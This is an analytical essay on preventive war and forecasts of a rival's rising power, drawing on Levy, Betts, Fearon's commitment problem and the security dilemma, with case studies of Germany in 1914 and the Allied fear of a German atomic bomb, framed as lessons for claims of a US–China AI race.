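# Preventive action justified by forecasts of a rival's advantage, and what it implies for claims of a US–China AI race

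## What preventive action is and how it depends on a forecast

Preventive action is a risky or expensive step that a government takes now to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later. Wars, arms races and secret weapons programmes have begun this way. Leaders act because they expect a power shift, a change in the relative strength of two states. They usually believe they have a window, a period in which acting is easier than it will be afterwards. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the trans-Siberian railway, once complete, would let Russia bring far more force to East Asia. People now make the same kind of argument about artificial intelligence when they make race claims, which are claims that a rival, usually China or the United States, is striving for a decisive capability and may reach it first.

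The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". Levy uses the term preventive war only for military force used against an adverse shift in military power, but lists other steps that serve the same aim, including covert action, building up armaments and finding allies. The historical cases mostly involve war, an arms build-up or secrecy. War, which includes an air strike on a single facility, is the hardest to reverse. A government can stop an arms build-up, but the rival can usually see it and may respond. Secrecy, often through a crash programme (an effort to build a capability as fast as possible at very high cost), delays the rival's response but leaves few people in a position to question the forecast behind the programme.

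### Prevention and pre-emption

A state attacks pre-emptively to forestall an enemy attack that it believes is imminent. Levy distinguishes pre-emption from preventive action by motive. Leaders who pre-empt do not want war but think they have no choice, whereas leaders who act preventively want a war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later.

Richard Betts, in *Striking First* (2003), emphasises evidence instead. His clearest case of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in June 1967. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, Arab leaders were talking of war, and Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long without wrecking its economy. Even then, the evidence of a coming attack was circumstantial. Preventive war requires much more evidence, because leaders must judge that a conflict will last for years and end in war. Betts thinks leaders can almost never know this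 well enough, and he could not find one past preventive war that he considered a good example.

Not everyone accepts the distinction between pre-emption and prevention. The US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, in the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, complained that officials and analysts had confused pre-emption, which is uncontroversial, with prevention, which is not. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study that the Pentagon later released, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that academics who criticise the blurring have trouble drawing the distinction themselves and that much of their criticism expresses a moral preference for peace. The philosopher Ezekiel Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that certainty separates the two, rather than closeness in time.

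Part of this disagreement is about labels. Betts cites a list of three pre-emptive wars that includes the First World War, while Levy uses the same war as an example of preventive motives. These classifications conflict less if prevention is, as Levy treats it, a motive that can be present in a war alongside others. But Betts and Vergara agree that the further off a danger is, the more leaders have to rely on prediction rather than observation.

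### The five parts of a forecast

As a case for preventive action, "They will soon be ahead of us" contains at least five predictions, about the rival's capability, its intent, the timing, how decisive the advantage would be, and whether the proposed action would help. Any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right.

Capability is what the rival will have, and governments can fear different capabilities in the same rival. Levy notes that in the mid-1930s France worried most about the growth of the German army, and Britain about German air power. A modest change in capability can also matter a great deal if it takes the rival past a threshold, most clearly when the rival acquires nuclear weapons.

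Intent is what the rival will do with its strength. Israeli leaders felt more pressure to strike after Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt in 1955 because they already believed a second round of war was inevitable. Intentions also change. Robert Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that decision makers who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors to it, so a correct reading of today's leaders may be a poor guide to the next ones.

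Timing covers both when a shift in power comes and how long it lasts. A fast shift leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement, which makes force look more attractive. A state that expects the shift to reverse has a reason to wait. According to Levy, the critical factor in Britain's appeasement of Germany was the expectation that Germany's gain in relative power would be temporary.

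People can agree on all of that and still disagree about whether the advantage would be decisive. Jervis recalls the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought the American margin of safety was large enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger the country, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. People now disagree in the same way about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. In a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would give a state little coercive power over a rival with well-protected nuclear forces. If he is right, there is less reason to take extreme measures to stop China from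 getting AGI first, however good the forecast of Chinese progress is.

Finally, Levy would ask how likely a limited strike is to work, how the target would respond, and how long the target would need to rebuild. If it could rebuild in a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. Israel's 1956 campaign in Sinai, fought alongside Britain and France, was a quick military success, but the three countries soon withdrew and the long-term threat remained. Betts thinks the campaign, if anything, embittered Egypt and helped bring on the 1967 war.

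The case for acting usually needs all five parts, and their uncertainties compound. If leaders are 80 per cent confident of each part, given that the parts before it are true, they should be only about 33 per cent confident of the whole (0.8 to the fifth power). At 90 per cent for each, the figure is 59 per cent. Real forecasts do not divide this neatly, and a date that slips by a year need not ruin the argument. Still, a leader who has excellent evidence about a rival's factories can easily become just as confident about parts of the forecast that have hardly any evidence. This matters because leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that for deterrence and stability the true rate of progress towards AGI matters less than what decision makers believe about it.

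### The commitment problem

Both sides suffer losses in a war, so some peaceful division of what they are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. Why, then, doesn't the rising state offer the declining one a deal?

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, answered that the rising state cannot make its offer believable because of a commitment problem. It can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will have the means and the incentive to ask for more, and no higher authority exists to hold it to its word.

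A stripped-down version with two periods shows how it works. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on. The declining state would win a war today with probability p₁ and a war tomorrow with probability p₂, and war costs it c per period. If it fights today, it can expect

2(p₁ − c)

over the two periods. If it keeps the peace, the best it can hope for today is the entire prize, 1. Tomorrow the rising state will press its demands until the other is only just willing to accept them, and that leaves the declining state with what it could get by fighting at that point, p₂ − c. Peace is therefore worth at most

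1 + p₂ − c.

Suppose p₁ is 0.9 and c is 0.1, so war today is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. With the armies, the prize and the costs of war today held fixed, the declining state's choice depends on its forecast. If it expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.3, peace is worth at most 1.2, and it fights. If it expects a fall to 0.75, peace is worth up to 1.65, and it does better to accept a generous offer. The break-even forecast is 0.7.

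A better bargain exists even when p₂ is 0.3. The declining state could take 0.85 of the prize in each period, for a total of 1.7. The rising state would keep a total of 0.3, whereas war today would gain it nothing on average if it bears the same costs. But both sides can foresee that tomorrow the rising state would have a 0.7 chance of winning, so fighting would be worth 0.6 to it and it would no longer settle for the 0.15 it had promised to accept.

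Powell (2006) generalised the result in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the change from one period to the next exceeds the surplus from peace, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. Powell also allows the rising state to be more generous tomorrow, keeping only what it could win by force. In the example, this lowers the break-even point from 0.7 to 0.5, and the declining state still fights at 0.3 and keeps the peace at 0.75. Pre-emption is a related problem, because where striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps talking hands that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden power shift. Powell adds a different route to war, in which a state could hold a rival off by arming but would have to pay for deterrence indefinitely, so a war to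 remove the threat may look cheaper.

The declining state in this argument fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. The worry was the bargaining power Iraq would hold if it dominated the oil supply; nobody thought it would go on to invade the United States. A rising state may avoid being attacked if it can reliably give up some of the sources of its new strength, which is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of territorial compensation.

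Both states in Fearon's model know p₁ and p₂. Actual leaders have only estimates, and they can do the same calculation with bad ones. The estimate for today matters more than the one for tomorrow, because a war now settles both periods. If the true value of p₁ is 0.7 instead of 0.9, war today is worth 1.2 and the break-even value of p₂ drops from 0.7 to 0.3. A government can therefore err by being too pessimistic about the future or too optimistic about the war it is about to start.

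### The security dilemma

Preventive action also changes the situation on which the forecast was based. The steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma. Before 1914, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also blockade Germany and seize its colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the German navy did threaten Britain, but the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were.

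A British army memorandum of 1903, quoted by Jervis, applied this reasoning to railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted some money. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without considering the fourth possibility, that neither country would build.

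The commitment problem and the security dilemma often appear together, but they call for different remedies. In the usual account of the security dilemma, states distrust each other because they cannot see each other's motives or because those motives may change. Better information and visibly defensive weapons can help. In Fearon's commitment problem, the two sides may fight even though they understand each other perfectly, so reassurance about present intentions does little. Scholars also disagree about how constant the security dilemma is. Jervis argued that it eases when states are hard to destroy and can safely wait and see, while Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face it and that it almost always makes them compete.

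Preventive action makes forecasts harder to judge. Suppose one government predicts that a rival will arm, arms first, and then watches the rival do so. The forecast has come true, but the rival may have armed only in response to the build-up. Counting the rival's new ships or missiles would not show whether it would have armed anyway.

### Judging a forecast afterwards

Even without that complication, a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a judgement was. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) gives the example of a well-shuffled deck of cards. It is right to say that the top card is unlikely to be an ace, even on the occasions when it turns out to be one.

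Their remedy is to look at many estimates together and measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. An analyst who makes ten predictions at 80 per cent is well calibrated if about eight come true. An overconfident colleague might also say 80 per cent each time but be right only half the time. The colleague is two and a half times as likely to miss on any one prediction (50 per cent against 20), so a single miss is only weak evidence of overconfidence. Five misses in ten are stronger evidence, because the colleague is about nine times as likely to produce them. Calibration alone isn't enough, because analysts also have to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. A forecaster who predicts a 10 per cent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains one day in ten, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an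 umbrella.

Decisions about preventive action seldom offer such a series, since a leader may face one or two in a career. Some parts of the forecast are also easier to check than others. Inspections or archives may eventually reveal how many missiles a rival had, but Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that estimates of leaders' preferences and mindsets can rarely be verified. Whether or not a forecast came true, it can deserve criticism for ignoring evidence available at the time, so a bad outcome can't always be excused as bad luck.

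The same questions apply to each case, from Berlin in 1914 to the present dispute over AI: what leaders forecast and on what evidence, who dissented and why, what the government did, what happened next, and what cannot be known. Dissent is especially useful because it shows what a careful person could have concluded before anyone knew the result. When a state attacks, it changes the future it was predicting, so historians cannot know how strong the rival would have become or how it would have used its strength. When leaders held back, historians can check the forecast against what happened, but they can only guess how a war would have gone.

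## Germany in 1914 and the forecast of Russian superiority

In the summer of 1914, Germany's military and foreign policy leaders believed that Russia would be too strong for them by about 1917. Germany lay between Russia and France, which had been allies since the 1890s. Its generals planned to send most of the army through Belgium against France, then move it east by rail before Russia could do much damage. Alfred von Schlieffen, the general who designed this strategy, assumed that Russia would need six weeks to mount an attack, according to the popular history site Mental Floss. A Russian army that could attack sooner would threaten the plan even if it fought no better.

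For a few years after 1905 the assumption looked safe. Russia had just lost a war to Japan, harvests were poor, and peasant unrest tied down infantry in the interior. In *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, David Stevenson (2016) traces Russia's recovery to a run of good harvests after 1909, which calmed the countryside and raised revenue that the Tsar's government spent largely on arms. In 1910 Russia reorganised its army so that units could reach wartime strength sooner. The reform also moved troops back from the German border and accompanied a defensive war plan, but Berlin and Vienna focused mainly on the faster mobilisation.

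### The Russian build-up

German leaders most feared the Russian army expansion called the Great Programme. Nicholas II approved it in October 1913, and the Russian parliament passed it on 7 July 1914, nine days after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. Over four years, it would raise the yearly intake of conscripts from 450,000 to 585,000, the peacetime army from 1.28 million men to 1.7 million, and the number of army corps in European Russia from 27 to 33. Each corps would have 108 field guns instead of 96.

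Railways mattered as much as troop numbers. France agreed to lend Russia 500 million francs a year on condition that Russia built its strategic lines within four years, and the generals wanted more than 5,000 kilometres of new track. Stevenson writes that by 1917–18 Russia would be able to move its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. He cites two letters to the German chancellor from Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, so the figure is best read as a German forecast.

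The scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online reports that German intelligence in 1906 thought Russia would need 30 days to mobilise. The Russian General Staff put the time at 16 to 18 days in 1911 and at 13 to 15 in 1913, although troops from the Caucasus and Central Asia would still take 40 days to arrive. By the same account, Germany could be ready against Russia in 12 days and its ally Austria-Hungary in 16. Austria-Hungary was also badly behind in railways. Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* reports that Austria-Hungary could run 153 trains a day to its deployment zones, against at least 260 on the Russian side.

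Most of the reduction in Russia's delay had therefore happened by 1913. If the German plan needed six weeks of delay, a war in 1914 could keep the delay from shrinking further but could not restore the time already lost.

German leaders also doubted that they could easily keep up. Spending on battleships and then on the army had pushed the government into deficit, and the one-off wealth tax that paid for the army law of 1913 had needed Socialist votes to pass. Stevenson judges that further rounds of spending would have been extremely difficult politically for Germany and Austria-Hungary, and less so for Russia, France and Britain.

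### What German leaders wrote and said

On 8 December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned Moltke and his senior admirals after learning that Britain would support France if Germany attacked it. Admiral Müller wrote in his diary (*The “War Council” (December 1912)*) that Moltke called war inevitable and added "the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz wanted to wait eighteen months so the navy could prepare. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because its opponents could afford to arm faster.

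Some historians, notably Fritz Fischer and John Röhl, have argued that Germany's leaders chose war at this meeting and postponed it to 1914. But Müller thought the meeting had produced "almost no results". He noted that Moltke wanted war soon but had not proposed an ultimatum that would put the blame on Russia or France. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not attend. The diary is good evidence of what Moltke expected, but only weak evidence that Germany's leaders had agreed on a plan for war.

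Moltke's predecessors had given the same advice. *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, in 1914-1918-online, recounts that his uncle, the elder Moltke, urged preventive war on Bismarck in 1875 and 1887, and that Schlieffen called for one in 1905. Political leaders did not act on this advice, and no great power attacked Germany in the years that followed. Because the general staff recommended war four times in forty years, under quite different balances of power, its recommendation in 1914 is weaker evidence of what the balance was then.

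In the spring of 1914 Moltke told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that "there was no alternative to waging a preventive war" while Germany could still more or less hold its own, as quoted by Mental Floss. This account comes from Jagow, who says he refused. He wrote it after the war, when he had reason to blame the army for the pressure for war. His picture of Moltke is still believable, because Moltke's deputy, Georg von Waldersee, was writing much the same thing in May 1914.

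In a 1914 memorandum, Moltke also asked for conscription without exemptions from October of that year, or October 1915 at the latest, because Russia could field a modernised and stronger army by 1917. The memorandum shows that he saw another way to respond to the forecast. It doesn't refute the idea that he wanted a preventive war, because a general can want a war and still ask for troops in case he doesn't get one. A retired colonel who edited the memorandum thought it did refute the idea, since it dealt only with long-term measures. The blog Wiser Today (2007) reproduces a passage on the dispute.

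By July Jagow had moved closer to Moltke's view. On 18 July he wrote to Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, who was warning against support for an Austrian attack on Serbia. Jagow wrote that in a few years Russia would have completed its Baltic fleet and strategic railways, would be ready to fight, and would crush Germany by weight of numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not run from a fight if one came. The letter is better evidence than the spring conversation because it dates from the crisis itself, although Jagow was trying to win over a critic and may have chosen his arguments accordingly.

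In his letter, Jagow used the forecast to argue both that Germany should be willing to fight a great war and that such a war was unlikely. He supposed that the Russians knew time was on their side and would want peace for a few more years, so they would probably let Austria-Hungary deal with Serbia.

The diary of Kurt Riezler, a close adviser to Bethmann Hollweg, is the fullest record of the chancellor's thinking and the most disputed. In the entries for 7 and 8 July 1914, the chancellor describes Russia as growing and growing, and weighing on Germany like a nightmare. He thinks Germany could hope to win a war, and that the crisis might break up the alliance between France and Russia if either country backed down. Karl Dietrich Erdmann published the diary in 1972. In 1983 Bernd Sösemann pointed out that the entries for these weeks are on loose sheets, while later ones are in notebooks, and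 argued that Riezler had reworked the loose sheets afterwards. Erdmann defended them as authentic.

If Riezler did rewrite the entries, he did so knowing how the war had gone, so single phrases in them are weak evidence. The general idea is also supported by what Bethmann Hollweg told the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann in 1918. He said that the war had been, in a sense, preventive, and that the generals had said Germany could still fight without defeat in 1914 but not two years later. He too was speaking in hindsight, but he had little to gain from admitting this.

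### How the forecast entered the July decisions

Austria-Hungary asked for German support against Serbia on 5 July. Its ambassador reported that Wilhelm thought Russia was not at all prepared for war, and that he would regret it if Vienna let such a favourable moment pass (text in World News Research's *The Blank Check*). The army's advice was similar. The war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, said his troops were ready. Moltke had told Bethmann Hollweg in March that the 1913 army law was already largely in force, whereas France had just called up two age groups at once, so two-thirds of its soldiers were new conscripts. Lambi, a historian of the German navy, concludes that the army saw the crisis as an opportunity for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912.

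On 5 July, German leaders had to decide whether to risk a great war, and the forecast of Russian superiority made either outcome look tolerable. If Russia gave way, Austria-Hungary would recover its position in the Balkans, and if Russia fought, Germany would at least be fighting in 1914 instead of 1917. Had they expected the balance of power to hold, they would have had more reason to restrain Vienna, as Bethmann Hollweg had done during the Balkan Wars.

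The hope that the war would stay local was gone by the end of July. Karl Kautsky, the socialist who collected the German foreign ministry's documents after the war, describes the quarrel inside the government in *The Guilt of William Hohenzollern*. On 23 July, the day Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told the Kaiser's staff that other powers were unlikely to intervene at once. Wilhelm, who was cruising off Norway, ordered his fleet home over the chancellor's objections because he thought Russia might mobilise.

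Meanwhile the German government assured other countries that it had known nothing of the ultimatum's contents, although the text had reached Berlin on 22 July, two days before they received it. Kautsky thought the government hid its part because most Germans would have opposed the war had they known. He also claimed that the Social Democrats could then have saved the peace, but that is a guess by a committed opponent of the old regime. The concealment is well documented, and because of it the Reichstag had no chance to ask whether a forecast about 1917 justified the risk.

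By 29 July Moltke was thinking in days, and the preventive argument for war was becoming a pre-emptive one. In a memorandum to the chancellor that day, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, he pressed for mobilisation against Russia and accepted that France would probably join the war. He also warned that the war would ruin the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. Russia ordered general mobilisation the next day. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, because its only plan for fighting Russia began with an attack on France.

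### How much the forecast explains

Fischer, whose books of the 1960s started the modern debate, held that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Europe and struck before their enemies grew strong enough to prevent it. In his account, they went to war out of ambition, and fear of Russia explains why they did so in 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), explains the war without appealing to ambition. He argues that Germany was the strongest military power in Europe, that its leaders expected Russia to overtake it, and that Bethmann Hollweg steered the crisis into a major war while making Russia look like the aggressor. In Copeland's account, Germany faced a severe form of the commitment problem, because no Russian promise about 1917 could have reassured it.

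In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads the responsibility much more widely. He argues that leaders in Vienna, Belgrade, St Petersburg and Paris also took great risks and misread one another, and he does not think the Germans were carrying out a plan for a continental war.

Copeland has most difficulty explaining the night of 29–30 July, when Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to accept mediation. He treats such messages as a way of shifting the blame to Russia. That may be so, but if moves towards peace also count as evidence of a wish for war, it is hard to see what could count against his theory. Clark has difficulty explaining 5 July, when Berlin could have refused to support its ally but encouraged it instead, with the military balance in mind.

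Stevenson's more limited position fits the documents better than either of the other two. He regards the arms race and the shift in the military balance as necessary for the war and critical to its timing, but not sufficient to explain it, and he does not find it proven that Germany armed to provoke a general war. He also notes that French staff officers were increasingly confident by 1911–12 that France and Russia could win, and that the Russian war and navy ministers backed a firm policy in July 1914. Both sides believed that Germany's coalition was in decline, which made the Germans readier to gamble and the Russians and French less willing to back down.

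### How the forecast turned out

German leaders were largely right about Russia's growing capability. The money, the law and the railway agreement were real, and much of the evidence was public. The 1917 date was a reasonable reading of Russia's own schedule, but that schedule could have slipped. Only one new corps and one rifle brigade existed when war broke out. The Russian finance minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, had spent the autumn of 1913 avoiding firm promises to the French and trying to replace some of the military railway lines with ones more useful for trade.

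Nobody can say whether Russia would have attacked once it was ready. In 1912 it had replaced its defensive war plan with one for the immediate invasion of both Germany and Austria-Hungary, though adopting this plan did not mean it had decided to start a war. In the winter of 1913–14 its leaders seriously considered landing 200,000 men at the Bosphorus and on the Turkish coast, but they gave up the idea because of its cost and their allies' lack of enthusiasm. Some of the Tsar's own conservatives dreaded a war. Pyotr Durnovo, a former interior minister, warned him in February 1914 that fighting Germany would probably end in revolution.

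There is better support for a milder version of the German fear, that a stronger Russia would give way less often. Russia accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1909 largely because its army was in no condition to fight, and in 1914, when it was stronger, it did not give way. Germany's leaders, however, spoke of Russia crushing them, which is a much greater danger than losing disputes over the Balkans.

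How decisive Russia's advantage would have been depended partly on how Germany responded. A quick Russian attack was most dangerous to a strategy that left East Prussia thinly defended for weeks. Germany could have adapted, and in 1914 it was already planning fortifications and trunk railways in the east. The first weeks of the war are a rough test. Russia invaded East Prussia in mid-August, far sooner than Schlieffen had assumed, and 1914-1918-online counts 26 Russian divisions, a third of them cavalry, against 16 German ones. The Germans still destroyed one of the two invading armies at Tannenberg, helped by very poor Russian command. But Russia's speed and numbers did matter, because Moltke sent two corps east from the western front, and they were missing from the battle of the Marne in September.

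German leaders were most wrong about their own prospects. The attack on France failed at the Marne, Moltke lost his command, and Germany fought for four more years and lost, with about two million of its soldiers dead. Bethmann Hollweg had hoped that Britain would stay out, although the December 1912 meeting had begun with a British warning that it would not. Moltke never believed Britain would stay out. In the two-period model of the commitment problem, the estimated chance of winning now matters more than the estimated chance of winning later. German officers had studied Russia's railways in detail, but they had much less evidence that their own plan would work.

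### Why the war destroyed the evidence

In 1917, the year for which Moltke had predicted Russian superiority, the Tsar abdicated and the Russian army began to fall apart. Neither this collapse nor the earlier Russian invasion of East Prussia shows whether the forecast was right. The army that collapsed had been at war for almost three years, had called up some 15 million men and had lost about two million dead. In peacetime it would have been smaller, better trained and undefeated, with a different government behind it. The invasion came after Germany had already declared war. By going to war, Germany's leaders prevented the army they had predicted from coming into existence and brought down the government that would have decided how to use it.

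Pre-war economic data give some indication of how quickly Russia was gaining on Germany. Angus Maddison's estimates put the two economies at almost the same size in 1913, although Russia had more than twice as many people. Paul Gregory estimated that Russia's economy grew a little over 3 per cent a year between 1885 and 1913, when Germany's was growing a little under 3 per cent. At those rates, Russia would have gained 1 to 2 per cent on Germany in three years. Even if Russia had grown twice as fast, it would have gained only about 10 per cent. The share of Russia's resources going to soldiers and railways was changing quickly, but that depended on good harvests, French loans and domestic peace.

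The Russian army's record in the war suggests that Russia could raise numbers more easily than quality. The Great Programme concentrated on front-line troops for a short war, and in 1914 the army had too few capable senior commanders, a problem that extra corps would not have solved. The railways performed better than their reputation suggests. According to 1914-1918-online's *Conditions of the Russian Railroads before the First World War*, they carried more traffic per route during the war than before it, despite serious delivery problems. By 1916 Russia had an army better suited to a long war, although it had built it under wartime pressure.

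This evidence suggests that Russia would probably have had a larger and faster army by 1917, but that Germany would probably not have been helpless against it. Germany had faced a similar situation in 1887, when the elder Moltke wanted war and a Continental arms race was just beginning. Both sides kept arming, and by 1893, as Stevenson describes, they had reached a fairly stable balance at a higher level of readiness without fighting.

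## Two secret weapons programmes: the atomic bomb and Soviet biological weapons

The German generals of 1914 could follow Russia's rearmament through budgets, loans and railway plans. The scientists who warned of a German atomic bomb in 1939 had very little evidence of that kind. They knew what physics might allow and which physicists were still in Germany, and they guessed the rest. Thirty years later, Soviet officials told their own scientists that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons, and again nobody had seen such a programme. Germany never made a full-scale attempt to build a bomb, and the United States had given up its biological weapons, but the American bomb project and the Soviet biological programme were both enormous.

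### The evidence in 1939

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom in December 1938. Within months physicists found that each splitting atom releases neutrons, which might split further atoms in a chain reaction. Nobody yet knew whether a bomb was feasible, but Germany had made the discovery and had two of the physicists best able to exploit it, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. According to the Nuclear Museum, Leo Szilárd, Enrico Fermi and Emilio Segrè were among the European physicists who were extremely worried about what Germany might do.

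On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilárd had helped to draft, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. The evidence about Germany took up a few lines at the end. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and Weizsäcker, whose father was a senior official in the foreign ministry, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium. These observations suggested that Germany was interested in uranium, which it certainly was, but they could not distinguish a bomb project from ordinary research.

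The letter asked for regular contact between the government and the physicists, some money for experiments, and attention to the supply of ore. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* describes it as a call for a Manhattan Project, but these requests were much smaller than that later American bomb programme. Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first grant was $6,000.

Early in 1939 Szilárd asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on the neutrons that fission releases. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and physicists did not generally stop until 1940, when those in America began sending such papers to a committee that could hold them back. This secrecy probably did some good. Fermi kept quiet about a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor, while German physicists, who had tested impure graphite, relied on heavy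 water, which was very scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried anything on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

### The decisions of 1941 and 1942

In the summer of 1941 a British committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took the British findings to Roosevelt, and on 9 October 1941 the president approved a much larger effort. From the beginning, there was also a case for the bomb that did not depend on Germany. The British report argued that the work would not be wasted if the war ended first, because no country would want to be caught without such a weapon.

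American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015), as the American bomb project moved from research to production. As American physicists became more confident that they could build a bomb soon, they became more worried that Germany was already doing so. In June Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine, but points out that it also helped his case for speeding up his own programme.

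Compton was right that the Germans knew roughly what he knew, but they had drawn a different conclusion. That same month, Belfield writes, the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to matter in the war. Labour and raw materials were short, and Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Wellerstein adds that the Germans thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed either.

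The Germans predicted the timing more accurately than Compton, whose memo assumed that American bombs would be ready in 1944. The first test took place in July 1945, three years after the German decision and two months after Germany had surrendered, even though the Americans had far more money and industry. But the Germans misjudged the Americans. When the British told a group of interned German physicists about Hiroshima, several refused to believe it. Heisenberg suggested that some amateur in America had fooled the officials, according to a transcript reproduced in Wellerstein's blog post *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013).

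### What the Allies learned about Germany

The Americans committed to producing a bomb in 1942 but had no effective intelligence effort against the German project until the autumn of 1943, when General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, took charge of intelligence. The British already had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, a chemist at a German scientific publisher who was spying for them. They could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, which suggested that he was not running a secret crash programme, and they saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would require. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German project was making no real progress.

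Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But reports kept arriving that Germany had enough raw material, and German scientists had shown an early interest, so he told the British that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He wanted every suspicious fact explained before he would rule the danger out, a standard few intelligence services could meet from outside the country.

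His staff also explained away evidence against a German bomb programme. In *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues), a set of reviews of Vince Houghton's history of American atomic intelligence, the political scientist Joshua Rovner recounts that German scientists were openly publishing on topics that American censors had closed. The Americans took this as a trick to make Germany look relaxed. British codebreakers found no sign of a bomb programme in the messages they read, but the Americans gave this little weight because they could not see the source themselves.

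The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe to seize laboratories, papers and people, settled the question. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it found documents showing that German work was small and far behind. Samuel Goudsmit, its chief scientist, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one in any reasonable time. Many years later he called the evidence "irrefutable" (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). According to Wellerstein, Goudsmit was less sure at the time, and Groves was not convinced until the Allies had captured the remaining German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

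Rovner defends this caution on the grounds that a false positive, or seeing a threat that did not exist, did little extra harm in a war the Allies already meant to fight until Hitler fell, while missing a real German bomb could have been catastrophic. This is a good argument for continuing to look, but it does not fully account for what the Allies did, because they also attacked the supposed programme. Between 1942 and 1944 they sent three commando raids and 140 heavy bombers against the heavy-water plant at Norsk Hydro in Norway and its stocks. The bombing, and the sinking of a ferry carrying heavy water, killed more than thirty people, most of them Norwegian civilians. In December 1944, a month after the Strasbourg discovery, the American agent Moe Berg took a pistol to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich, ready to shoot him if Germany seemed close to a bomb, but decided that it was not.

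### Why the project continued

By the summer of 1944 officials had begun to speak of the race in the past tense. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress in February that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, and in June he told some of the same people that it had been in one at the start. The programme did not slow down. Timothy McDonnell, another contributor to the roundtable, observes that only the rationale changed, and that with Germany close to defeat, the main concern became that the Soviet Union might one day be an enemy. Wellerstein emphasises a gradual shift towards Japan as the target. Bush had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind.

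The project was also too expensive to abandon quietly. In its peak year it consumed 0.4 per cent of American GDP, according to Belfield, and President Truman put the total at two billion dollars when he announced the bombing of Hiroshima. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, reminded Roosevelt of the cost and warned that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed.

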